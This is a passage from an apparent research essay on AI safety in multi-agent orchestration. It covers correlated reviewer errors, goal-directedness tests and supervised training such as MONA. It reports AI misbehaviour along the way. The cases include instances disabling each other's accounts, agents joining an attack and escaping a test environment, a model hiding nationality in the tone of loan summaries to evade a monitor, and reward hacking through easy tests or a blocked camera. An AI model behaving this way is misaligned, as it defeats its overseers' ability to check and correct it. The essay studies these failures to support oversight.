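Current models' errors are not independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made the same errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

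Recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. But when one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times as often as if their errors were independent.

Researchers often measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if one model's errors are unrelated to another's and 1 if the two always err together. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different makers and 0.40 between three Gemini models from Google. Using models from several companies therefore didn't measurably reduce the overlap in errors. Part of the overlap arises because some questions are hard for every leading model, but adjusting for difficulty didn't remove all of it.

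We can convert a correlation into an equivalent number of independent reviewers. For k reviewers with an average correlation of r, the formula is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Under the formula, adding more similar models can never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Some of the 51 may not be clear errors, since Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree.

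The benefit of using different models varies by task:

- For rough numerical estimates by small models, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models.
- For forecasts of real events, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
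- For computer code, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, combined five versions of each program by majority vote. This gave 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the versions came from one model.

Subagents that run the same model are therefore usually the worst choice as reviewers, but a model from a different company may not be much better.

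These measurements cover honest mistakes, so they don't directly test Drexler's argument about collusion. Two models could share many blind spots and still report each other's misconduct. Anderson worries about a different shared failure, in which something in a common environment leads one instance of a model to misbehave and other instances react the same way. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents adopted a plan from a message board, suggests this concern is realistic. Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally from another family, which could help against this kind of failure even where it does little against ordinary mistakes.

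### What mixed models and whole-system tests can restore

Reviewers can be useful without being fully independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about programs written in several versions, which can still reduce errors by a worthwhile amount when their failures are correlated, though not by as much as if they failed independently.

The mathematics of voting supports this. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) assumes that a shared factor influences every voter, and derives the error rate that remains however many models vote. If each voter is right 90% of the time and the correlation between their underlying tendencies to err is 0.5, a majority of any number of voters will still be wrong at least 3.5% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces that minimum to about 0.2%.

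Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and those of smaller open models had an average correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open models to six leading ones made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the open models were also much less accurate. The majority of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed group did best.

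Developers can also choose reviewers by measuring how their errors differ. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that using an auditor from another model family didn't reduce the errors it shared with the model it was checking. The auditor whose errors overlapped least helped most, by 10 percentage points, and it came from the same family. The comparison covered only six arrangements, so it's suggestive at best. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more optimistic result for mixed committees, whose errors differed enough for majority voting to work in practice.

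Voting may also be the wrong way to use reviewers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. A lone dissenter can be valuable if any disagreement sends the question to a person instead of to a vote. However, 15 models will often disagree, and the person has to settle every case.

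None of this would have caught the liver failures, because even five excellent reviewers, each checking one subagent's report, would find nothing wrong. To catch that kind of failure, developers have to test the whole system. *Pandora's Toolbox* observes that a system of agents is a bigger agent. Developers can therefore test it as they would a single agent. For example, they could give the drug review 40 papers with evidence of a known danger scattered among them and see whether the final report mentions it.

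Such tests restore some confidence, but dividing the work was supposed to make them less necessary. Their results are also harder to generalise when an orchestrator assembles a new team for every task. Shen and colleagues found that team structure made little difference, which is encouraging because results from a few teams may then apply to others. Their results for Opus 4.5 are less encouraging, because a developer who tested only the consultancy and sepsis tasks would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

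Training might even help a model choose better reviewers. Sakana AI's Conductor selects from several companies' models and is rewarded for right answers, so its training could favor pairing models that catch each other's mistakes. Kimi K2.5's orchestrator could not choose among different companies' models during training, because its subagents were all earlier versions of the same model.

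## Whether the trained system is one goal-directed policy

If developers have to test a team of agents as though it were one bigger agent, the last promised benefit of decomposition, avoiding a single agent with a goal, is also in doubt. In a hand-written recipe, no component works towards a particular verdict on the drug. But an orchestrator is rewarded in training for the right verdict, so training may turn the divided system back into a single agent with a goal.

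This worry combines three claims: that the trained system is one policy, that it is goal-directed, and that it has lasting goals beyond the task. Each claim needs its own test, because some can be true without the others. A company can pursue a goal without being one policy. A chess program is one policy and pursues checkmate, but it has no goals beyond the game.

### When several agents are one policy

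We can ask whether all the parts run on the same weights, whether one reward shaped all their decisions, and whether any one component has access to the whole task.

People disagree about how much shared weights matter. In the 2023 discussion under *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, one participant argued that copies of GPT-4 had the same values and memories, with no factions or modular structure, and that they would act as one entity if they ever acted together. Another replied that prompts could give the copies different values, and that nobody had yet seen groups of them coordinate.

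Instances of the same model have worked both against each other and together. At Anthropic, three instances of one Claude model disabled each other's accounts, although only their assignments differed. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents, most of them running one model, joined a common attack. So shared weights don't guarantee a shared purpose, and different prompts can be enough to turn instances against each other.

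*MAS-Orchestra* (Ke, Ming and colleagues, 2026) defines a single-agent system as having one "reasoning locus" with one goal, which means that one model instance does all the planning and acting in one control loop. In a multi-agent system, several agents have their own goals and exchange messages. The definition doesn't mention weights. It comes closest to addressing whether one component sees the whole task. That is probably the most important of the three questions for safety, because a component that sees only five trials can't easily steer the verdict on 40.

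### What counts as goal-directed

A goal-directed policy tries another method when one is blocked, and keeps the same goal while it works through subtasks. We could test whether the orchestrator adapts by removing the methods sections from six of the 40 papers and seeing whether it looks for the trials' registration records instead. We could test whether it keeps its goal by planting an interesting but irrelevant question in one paper and seeing whether the review drifts towards it.

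An agent can fail such tests because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't use the skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with this measure:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

Testing an agent on each subtask separately gives an estimate of how well it could do on the whole task. Suppose random choices would give the right verdict on 50% of drugs, an orchestrator's skills at reading and combining would allow 90%, and it actually gets 80%. It gains 30 of the 40 percentage points above chance that its skills would allow, so its goal-directedness on this measure is 0.75.

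Everitt and colleagues used tasks with toy blocks. In one, an agent builds a tower that falls over partway through, and can either give up or start again. In others, it has to measure blocks before it builds with them. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Models often measured a block carefully when that was the whole task, but carelessly when it was the first step of a larger one. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to current orchestrators, but the measure still works. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds controlled changes to the environment, as well as tasks with intermediate goals, so it fits delegated work better.

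Persistence can also come from the code around a model. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, asked agents to keep working until a checker had confirmed a requested number of distinct items. In one set of tasks, agents never finished with a standard controller or with one that checked for completion before letting them stop. With a controller that tracked the remaining work, they finished 25% to 50% of the time. The model still did the work, but ordinary code kept it working toward the target. A system can therefore be more goal-directed than its policy, and people can read and change the code that makes it so.

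*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* gives a reason to expect more of this persistence inside the policy. An agent that switched to a new target at every obstacle would rarely finish a long task, so an agent that reliably carries out long plans must be good at steering towards particular outcomes. If that's right, developers who train models on longer tasks are training goal-directedness, whether or not they mean to. But the argument only covers persistence until a task is done, not what the agent would do afterwards.

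### What counts as a lasting goal

*Agents in the Large* (2026) treats an agent's long runs and memory as part of an ordinary bounded task as long as they serve that task's objective, so neither is evidence of a lasting goal. The agent's scope grows only when it starts to control conditions that persist from one task to the next.

We could test this by letting an orchestrator finish the drug review with money left in its budget and a way to influence the next review. An agent without lasting goals should stop. In a harder test, the orchestrator could improve its prospects in later reviews only by doing worse in this one. An agent that cares only about the present verdict would have no reason to make that sacrifice. We would also have to check that the orchestrator hadn't been instructed to do this.

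A system can keep the ability to act without keeping a goal. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists several things that can persist separately, including memories, learned procedures, and permission to act. If the orchestrator still has a hospital database password after the review, that is a hazard even if it has no further plans. The same survey finds much stronger evidence that agents can complete bounded episodes than that they can manage obligations over weeks or months.

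### Applying the tests

The table shows how the tests apply to the five ways of organising the drug review, and to Kimi K2.5 and the Conductor, two examples of a trained orchestrator with frozen subagents.

| Arrangement | Same weights in every part? | One reward for every part? | Who sees the whole task? | Can it change its means when blocked? | What keeps it on its aim? | Goals beyond the task? |
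|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Usually | No | The people who wrote it | No | The program | Not shown, and almost no way to act on one |
| Prompted model in a fixed scaffold | Usually | No | The people who wrote the scaffold | Only within one part | The scaffold | Not shown |
| Trained orchestrator, frozen subagents | Varies | No, only the orchestrator | The orchestrator | Yes, if it sees results before it finishes planning | Its training | Not shown |
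| Kimi K2.5 | No, but the subagents are earlier versions of the same model | No, only the orchestrator | The orchestrator | Yes | Its training | Not shown |
| Conductor | No, except when it assigns a step to itself | No, only the Conductor | The Conductor, before work starts | Only in the version that can call itself | The written plan | Not shown |
| Orchestrator and subagents trained together | Yes, if one model plays both roles | Yes | The orchestrator | Yes | Training of both roles | Not shown |
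| One model in one context | Yes | Yes | The model | Yes | Its training | Not shown |

Only a single model and a jointly trained model that plays both roles clearly count as one policy. K2.5 is better described as one goal-directed policy that uses others. The basic Conductor is an odd case because it is trained to write plans that lead to right answers, but it can't react to what happens after it has written a plan. If the second of five steps fails, the remaining steps run anyway.

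### The argument that the danger returns

Even if K2.5 isn't strictly one policy, there is a serious argument that it poses the same safety problem as one:

- Reward for the final result favours ways of dividing the work that serve that result.
- The orchestrator alone holds the whole plan.
- The subagents therefore become its instruments.
- So whether the system is safe depends on whether the orchestrator is.

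On this view, decomposition folds back into the single agent it was meant to replace, and that agent now has many hands.

### Does the reward shape the division?

Ke and colleagues trained an orchestrator with a reward that taught it to split up the work in one setting but not in another. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For mathematics and science questions, where the orchestrator could use at most one subagent, it learned within 20 training steps to hand over the whole task every time, mostly to the kinds of subagent that did best when working alone. For web research, where it could create any number of subagents, it learned to start three or four searches at once and have another agent combine the findings.

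But training doesn't always find the division that works best. Ke and colleagues also compared orchestrators trained from reasoning models, which work through problems at length, with orchestrators trained from ordinary instruction-following models. The reasoning models often solved the problem themselves and then passed it to one simple subagent, even when that subagent was better at such problems. They scored lower as a result. In the drug review, an orchestrator like this might settle on a verdict from memory and then ask a single subagent about it. The trace would show delegation, even though it had contributed little.

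A policy can also divide work in a way that serves the result without aiming at the result. In a well-known case, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run right. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the general point that training favours any pattern of thought that leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. The pattern may be as simple as a tendency to close every bracket. An orchestrator that always gives each subagent five papers may have learned only that habit.

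Some evidence, however, suggests that training can produce the real aim. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents. According to the first copy's documents, the system that grades its code rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reversed this. If the first copy then used list comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the 50-point gap would measure how much more the model followed the grader than the leadership.

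Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions saved during a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as the run went on, while gaps that didn't involve the grader stayed small. In a separate test, whether a late version kept a promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or completing the task.

This suggests that reward can make a policy aim at whatever it believes the grader will reward, which is worse than aiming at the task. If another model grades a report on its apparent quality, an orchestrator with this tendency might choose subtasks that make the report look impressive. But o3 is an older model, and it worked alone in these tests. The method also can't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it to protect some other goal, so we can learn little from it about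 lasting goals.

### Does the orchestrator alone hold the plan?

In K2.5, the main agent writes every assignment and reads every report, while each subagent sees only its own part. In other systems, developers have limited this role. The Conductor and the orchestrator in *MAS-Orchestra* write the whole plan at once, without seeing any results. *SwarmBench* goes further by hiding part of the task's context from the main agent and forbidding it to use tools or answer the question itself, so that the test measures orchestration rather than knowledge.

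Giving one component a view of everything is therefore a design choice. Developers could have one model write the plan and another combine the reports, as Drexler wanted. The system would probably perform worse, because a planner that never receives the results of its plan can't fix it.

An orchestrator that holds the plan may still be bad at using its subagents' results. *SwarmBench* had a model score how well orchestrators divided tasks, delegated them and combined the results, and combining was consistently the weakest of the three. An orchestrator can lose control of the verdict by misreading what its subagents report.

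### Are the subagents its instruments?

The subagents are part of one goal-directed policy in the sense that they do what the orchestrator assigns and it decides what to do with their reports. But defenders of the divided design can reply that frozen subagents aren't optimised for the orchestrator's aim. In Kimi Team's training, the final reward can't train a subagent to slant its report towards a favourable verdict, whereas in joint training it could. The Conductor's workers are even more separate, because most come from other companies, which trained them for their own purposes and with their own rules about what to refuse.

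Freezing subagents keeps them from acquiring the orchestrator's aim, but they can still serve it. A frozen subagent may search diligently for grounds to count trial 18 as placebo-controlled simply because that is its assignment. An orchestrator can also learn which wordings get a refusal. In the tests in *Delegated Misalignment*, models didn't reliably refuse harmful requests once one agent directed others, which suggests that a subagent's own tendency to refuse is weak protection.

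Separate subagents can still catch false information that a single agent may accept. Ke and colleagues added a note with a wrong answer to each of several linked subtasks. A single agent often accepted the notes, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. Teams did much better. In one example, the orchestrator gave conflicting subtasks to different subagents and appointed another as moderator, which identified the false information. This is the kind of cross-checking that Drexler hoped for. However, the orchestrator learned to arrange it because right answers depended on it, and a reward for right answers gives it no reason to appoint a moderator that would question its aims.

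### How much of the safety question returns?

The safety of a system like K2.5 depends mostly on its orchestrator. A developer who wants to know whether the review will be honest should first find out what the orchestrator does when honesty lowers its score. But an orchestrator with good aims could still lose the eight cases of liver failure as information passes between its subagents, and subagents can pick up aims from each other, as the agents in the July attack did. Developers therefore need to test the whole system as well as the orchestrator.

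Even if the orchestrator is goal-directed, it has to put its plan into words and act through requests that people can read, unless the software encrypts them. If a Conductor plan tells three models to assess the evidence and a fourth to "make the case that the drug works", a reviewer can stop it before any worker starts. K2.5 plans as reports arrive, so a person would have to approve each round of assignments.

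*WybeCoder* (2026) describes a benefit of this sort in programming with mathematical proofs of correctness. The system's progress was easy to interpret when it split the work into subgoals. Splitting also gave better results with Gemini 3, but a single agent working step by step did better with GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. A developer using one of those last three models would have had to accept weaker results to make progress easy to interpret.

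### Need finite tasks produce lasting goals?

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler gives the main argument that a highly capable system needn't have the kind of persistent, unbounded goal that would lead it to protect itself. Evolution made self-preservation basic to animals because those that failed at it left no descendants. Developers instead select models for how well they do tasks, and a model's own survival isn't part of that objective.

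This fits what we know of K2.5's training. Each attempt ends with a score, and nothing that happens afterwards can raise it. An orchestrator that used steps to prepare for next month's reviews would have fewer left for the current one, so training would discourage doing that.

Training can only discourage what shows up in behaviour. A policy with lasting goals might do each task as well as possible because good scores keep its goals intact or lead to wider use. It would then produce the same results, and earn the same reward, as a policy whose only goal is the task. Such a policy would have to understand its training and plan around it, which makes it a less natural product of training than a simple task-solver, but the scores can't rule it out.

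Drexler's argument is also weaker when tasks affect each other. If agents share notes, or one agent's output becomes the next one's input, behaviour that reaches beyond the current task can be useful. Separate rewards would penalise an agent for helping later tasks when this lowers its score on its own task, but a shared reward might encourage it. Developers can therefore weaken the case for expecting only bounded goals without deciding to build an agent with lasting goals.

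### Are single models absorbing the parts?

The folding-back argument may become less relevant if developers stop dividing work because one model does it just as well. That will depend largely on how much better, if at all, a team of models performs than a single model with the same resources.

Teams of models often add nothing on standard test questions. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, compared results from nine earlier studies. Many researchers had compared a team with one answer from one model, which gives the team credit for the extra computing it uses. It is fairer to let the single model answer several times and take the majority answer. In one of the nine studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average and a debate among five agents 71.5%, but a vote among five independent answers reached 74.7%. Across the nine studies, teams were 4.2 percentage points behind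 a single model that could answer repeatedly or had a matched budget.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a theoretical reason. If all the agents have the same evidence, their messages can't give any of them new information about the answer. Exchanging messages is then only one way to use more compute, and often not the best one. Agents with different evidence, such as subagents that have read different papers, can tell each other something new.

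*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for questions that require linking several facts. A single agent matched or beat teams of agents when both used the same number of reasoning tokens. The paper's theory predicts that teams can compete when a single agent makes poor use of a long context, or when the teams use more compute.

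Whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that decentralised teams did 9.2% better on web navigation, where agents can explore in parallel. On planning tasks in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Coordination also tended to reduce performance when the single agent was already strong.

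Ke and colleagues found the same dependence on model strength in a more controlled experiment. When the worker was a weak 7-billion-parameter model, orchestrated teams beat a single agent on most kinds of problem, but not on long chains of dependent steps. With a much stronger worker, the gains largely disappeared, though teams still resisted misleading notes better. They concluded that teams are most useful on tasks near the limit of what a single agent can do.

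*SwarmBench* looks more favourable to teams. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model that appears in both roles, averaged 33.05 as an orchestrator and 23.76 alone. As an orchestrator, it gained most on questions about long collections of documents but scored lower on downloading batches of files. It could also hand work to other models in that role, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting work among copies of Haiku.

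### Subagents across three generations of models

The best evidence on whether teams are losing their advantage comes from Lyu, Yin and Zhang (*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, 2026). They had OpenAI's Codex rebuild whole programs, with and without permission to use subagents. The agents could run the original program but couldn't see its source code or the tests used to score their work.

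On one hard task, a database tool called atlas, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests working alone and 77% with subagents. But it reached 75% alone when Lyu and colleagues added a short instruction to examine the original program's behaviour before starting. Most of the team's apparent benefit came from more checking, which doesn't require a team. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone without the instruction, and subagents added only two points.

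Lyu and colleagues conclude that the gain shrinks as single agents learn to check their own work. Their figures for 16 hard tasks support this, but their random sample of 30 tasks, which includes 10 hard ones, doesn't show the same decline.

| Gain from subagents, in percentage points | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, sixteen hard tasks | 8.8 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Average, 30 random tasks | 1.2 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
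| Median, the ten hard tasks in the random sample | 2.0 | 5.6 | 8.4 |

More than half of the 4.7-point gain comes from a single task on which GPT-6.1 Sol did very badly alone. Most comparisons rest on one to three runs, and two runs of the same setup with GPT-5.6 Sol differed by about seven points on average. On atlas, a single model now achieves the gain that used to require a team, but it is still uncertain whether this is a general trend. It is clearer that teams cost more. On the random tasks, they cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as single agents, and at equal cost a single agent did at least as well.

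Lyu and colleagues found that subagents also contributed a fresh start and better-organised code. A single agent that had worked for hours tended to keep making small changes to the same code, and a new session with an empty conversation made faster early progress in all six comparisons. In very long runs on three tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone typically put its whole program in one file, while its team used 20 files. GPT-6.1 Sol, also working alone, used 21.

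A single agent can therefore get at least part of each advantage. But for safety, a program that one agent writes in 21 files isn't equivalent to work divided among 20 subagents, because there are no assignments or separate reports for a reviewer to read.

Some results still favor teams. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 13 to 19 points higher with subagents on three hard tasks, at roughly three to five times the cost, although each result came from one run. On one of the three tasks in the very long runs, OpenAI's models did clearly better with a team at equal cost. But dividing the work can leave gaps. In an attempt to rebuild the programming language Lua, the main agent gave nine libraries to separate subagents, but no agent was assigned to build a connection between the libraries and the core. Most of the tests that the team failed and a single agent passed depended on that connection.

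### Did agents displace tools?

Gwern Branwen predicted that AI systems that act would displace systems that only advise, partly because systems that can choose their methods more freely perform better. He was largely right about software. Codex and Claude Code edit files, run programs and decide what to try next, and *SwarmBench* and the coding studies now assume that agents have this freedom. Even when people keep specialised tools, an agent often decides when to use them.

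Drexler reads the same developments as support for his view. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he points out that multi-component systems have become dominant and that orchestration is now central. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he argues that even being a generalist is becoming a specialised role. He has a good case that current agents mostly do bounded tasks for clients, but a much weaker one that many different specialists do them, because the orchestrator and its subagents often run the same general model, and single agents match teams on much of the work when their budgets are equal.

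So Gwern's forecast has held up better on how AI systems pursue goals, while Drexler's has so far held up better on which goals they pursue. Developers have given agents increasing freedom in how they work, but most of the evidence still concerns assigned tasks with a definite end. The success of agents over tools therefore doesn't by itself show that Drexler's fears about open-ended agents have come true. The evidence also doesn't count strongly against lasting goals, since hardly anyone has run the tests that would reveal them.

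## Training methods that keep the steps under supervision

Many of the problems with trained orchestrators arise because the reward depends only on the final result. Ought wanted people to supervise the steps instead. Developers can move in that direction by changing what they reward, or by keeping the same reward and restricting which agents learn and how the agents communicate.

A step with its own score is still unsupervised if that score comes from the final result. *COLLATOR* (2026) scores one field of an orchestrator's plan by changing only that field and comparing the rewards for the two plans. *MAS-Gate* (2026) combines a reward for the right answer with the measured impact of each part of the run. Such methods help with credit assignment, but if telling a subagent to "find grounds for counting trial 18 as placebo-controlled" raises the score, they will only reinforce that instruction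 more efficiently.

### Approval before the results arrive

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a way to train a model on an overseer's judgment of each step. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and for an orchestrator it would work like this:

1. The orchestrator takes one step, such as writing an assignment.
2. Before seeing any consequences, an overseer estimates how much the step will help with the rest of the task. This estimate is the approval.
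3. Training adds the approval to whatever reward the step earns immediately, and adjusts the model to increase that sum.
4. The orchestrator takes its next step, which gets its own approval. No later reward counts towards an earlier step.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a step to increase its own reward plus all later rewards. The table shows the difference, using invented numbers for a drug review in which the grader prefers firm verdicts.

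| Assignment | Approval | Expected reward for the verdict | What ordinary training increases | What MONA increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Decide whether trial 18 used a placebo" | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| "Find grounds for counting trial 18 as placebo-controlled" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training favours the slanted assignment because it leads to a firm verdict, even though it gets less approval. MONA favours the neutral assignment because the slanted one looks less useful to the overseer, who doesn't have to work out how it would lead to a firm verdict later.

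MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses two or more steps to earn an undeserved reward that it could not earn in one. It does not prevent cheating within a single step.

### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, for instance by giving them all the same answer. Its programs passed these tests but did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote better programs, although both methods used the same scores for each step. The setup was somewhat artificial, because the prompt told Gemini it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement.

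The second experiment matters more for delegation because one step produces a message that the next step relies on. Gemini rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

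Ordinary training produced a model that almost never triggered the monitor but scored higher than was possible without knowing the applicant's nationality. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, it described a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed the nationality to English and nothing else, the model wrote that the applicant had very little disposable income. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

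Those summaries were entirely in readable English, so this is direct evidence that readable text can carry a hidden message. The monitor probably didn't cause the hiding, because the model still hid the information in a run where the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them.

The third experiment used a simple simulated grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera could push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. A fully short-sighted agent didn't learn this trick, but agents trained to consider more future steps did. When the approval was inaccurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well. But even when the approval was very noisy, there was some number of steps the agent could look ahead and do the task well without cheating.

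### Why a trial run can't replace approval

Having people approve each assignment is expensive, so a developer might prefer to test assignments automatically. The orchestrator writes an assignment, frozen subagents carry it out, and the quality of the result replaces human approval.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. A frozen model decided on the loan from the rewritten application, and its success determined the approval the rewrite received. The hidden signals came back, because the model in training learned which tone would steer the frozen one. An orchestrator with frozen subagents, like Kimi K2.5's, would have a similar incentive to find wordings that steer them.

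Approval is safest when overseers ask whether a step would help them if they had to finish the task themselves. But this limits the model most, so Farquhar and colleagues expect that overseers should usually predict how useful the step will be if the model continues the task. Overseers could also consult better forecasters, such as a research team or a prediction market. This carries some risk, because traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and never mention why. Basing approval on simulated results is less safe still, and basing it on real results is ordinary reinforcement learning.

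### MONA for an orchestrator

In the drug review, the overseer would see each assignment, including the subagent's tools and budget, and approve it before the subagent reports. A correct verdict could still earn a reward, but that reward would train only the step that writes the verdict. Training would give the orchestrator no incentive to divide the work so as to quietly set up a favourable conclusion.

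The developer would have to choose the size of a step carefully. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. If the orchestrator writes 40 assignments at once, they count as one step, and the overseer could miss a slanted one. Even a single assignment might start a subagent that takes a hundred steps of its own, and an overseer who approves the assignment has not supervised those steps.

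A person can't approve every step in a large training run. According to Zhang, Moonshot reported that K2.5 could coordinate up to 100 subagents over 1,500 steps. A model would have to give most of the approvals, perhaps after being trained on a sample of human ones. The orchestrator could then learn to write assignments that get approved without being useful. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't remove the incentive to do this.

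Training with MONA would also lose good ideas that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. It would probably never have learned that move under MONA. An orchestrator might discover that a strange way of grouping trials catches more errors, but it wouldn't be rewarded for this until an overseer could see why it helps.

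The overseer's foresight also limits how much MONA can help with failures of the whole system. An overseer who thinks about rare side effects will prefer assignments that ask for every case of liver failure, so that the orchestrator can add them up. Otherwise, the overseer will approve assignments that let those cases go unreported.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, since catching and correcting bad behaviour was still practical. Agents have since broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, so the case for trying it on orchestrators is stronger now. But the experiments with language models had only two steps, so they don't show how much performance would suffer over dozens of rounds of delegation. MONA also removes only the incentive that training gives a model to plan several steps ahead. The model could still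 do so because of goals or habits it acquired elsewhere.

### Rewarding a plan that runs

Developers can also reward the decomposition itself. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this with a simple check. Its orchestrator works towards one intermediate goal, or milestone, at a time. For each milestone, it writes a plan that lists the subtasks, the worker assigned to each and the earlier results each subtask needs.

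A program gives a plan a completeness reward of 1 if the plan has all the required fields, names real workers, contains no circular dependencies and produces a result when it runs. Otherwise the reward is 0. This reward has a tenth of the weight of the performance reward. With it, 95.4% of plans were executable, compared with 60.4% without it.

No person or model judges whether the subtasks make sense. A plan with the single subtask "solve the whole problem" would pass the completeness check if the worker returned something. The prompt includes an instruction to write milestones that someone could verify independently, but the check doesn't test for this.

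To calculate the performance reward, Liu and colleagues return to the same point in a run, try alternative milestones or plans, and measure how often each leads to a right answer. The reward also takes into account the number of attempts, so a decision followed by one success in one attempt gets 0.83, while one followed by four successes in four attempts gets 0.996. This gives precise feedback on each decision, but it's still outcome supervision.

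The orchestrator came first on all seven benchmarks, beating the strongest competitor by 0.7 to 3.8 percentage points. Without milestones, its scores fell by 3.9 to 6.0 points and the workers used 27% to 85% more tokens. This second result is more encouraging for safety, because stopping at intermediate goals improved performance while also giving a reviewer natural places to check the work.

### Learning which plans win

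Tsang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Multi-Agent Orchestration*, train a separate model, OrchRM, to judge an orchestrator's plans. They use material that agents produced during earlier runs to build pairs of a winning and a losing plan. OrchRM learns to give each plan a score, s, so that the chance of plan A beating plan B is:

1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If plan A scores two points higher than plan B, its predicted chance of winning is about 88%. Once trained, OrchRM can score a plan without running any subagents. This cut token use in training by up to a factor of ten. OrchRM also raised accuracy by up to 8% in tests where the system uses extra computation on each question.

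OrchRM judges a plan before it runs, as MONA requires, but it learns its standards from earlier runs, without human annotations. If slanted assignments tended to win in those runs, OrchRM could learn to prefer them. An orchestrator could also exploit OrchRM by imitating superficial features of winning plans, such as a reassuring final check that does nothing.

### Learning from subagents' complaints

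*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a subagent pause, report its progress and what is blocking it, and request a particular change, with evidence attached. The orchestrator can then change the subagent's task, information, tools or budget, or stop it.

These requests also become training material. A model with the same base as the orchestrator reads the orchestrator's original decision and the subagent's actions and requests, then judges whether the decision caused the problem. An unclear assignment counts as a bad decision, but a user changing their mind doesn't. If the decision was the cause, the judge writes a hint about what would have been better. Training then moves the orchestrator towards the choices that a copy of it makes after reading the hint. It also reinforces decisions from successful runs.

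Feng and colleagues applied this to a small orchestrator with 9 billion weights that had already learned from expert examples. GAIA2 is a test in which the situation can change during a task.

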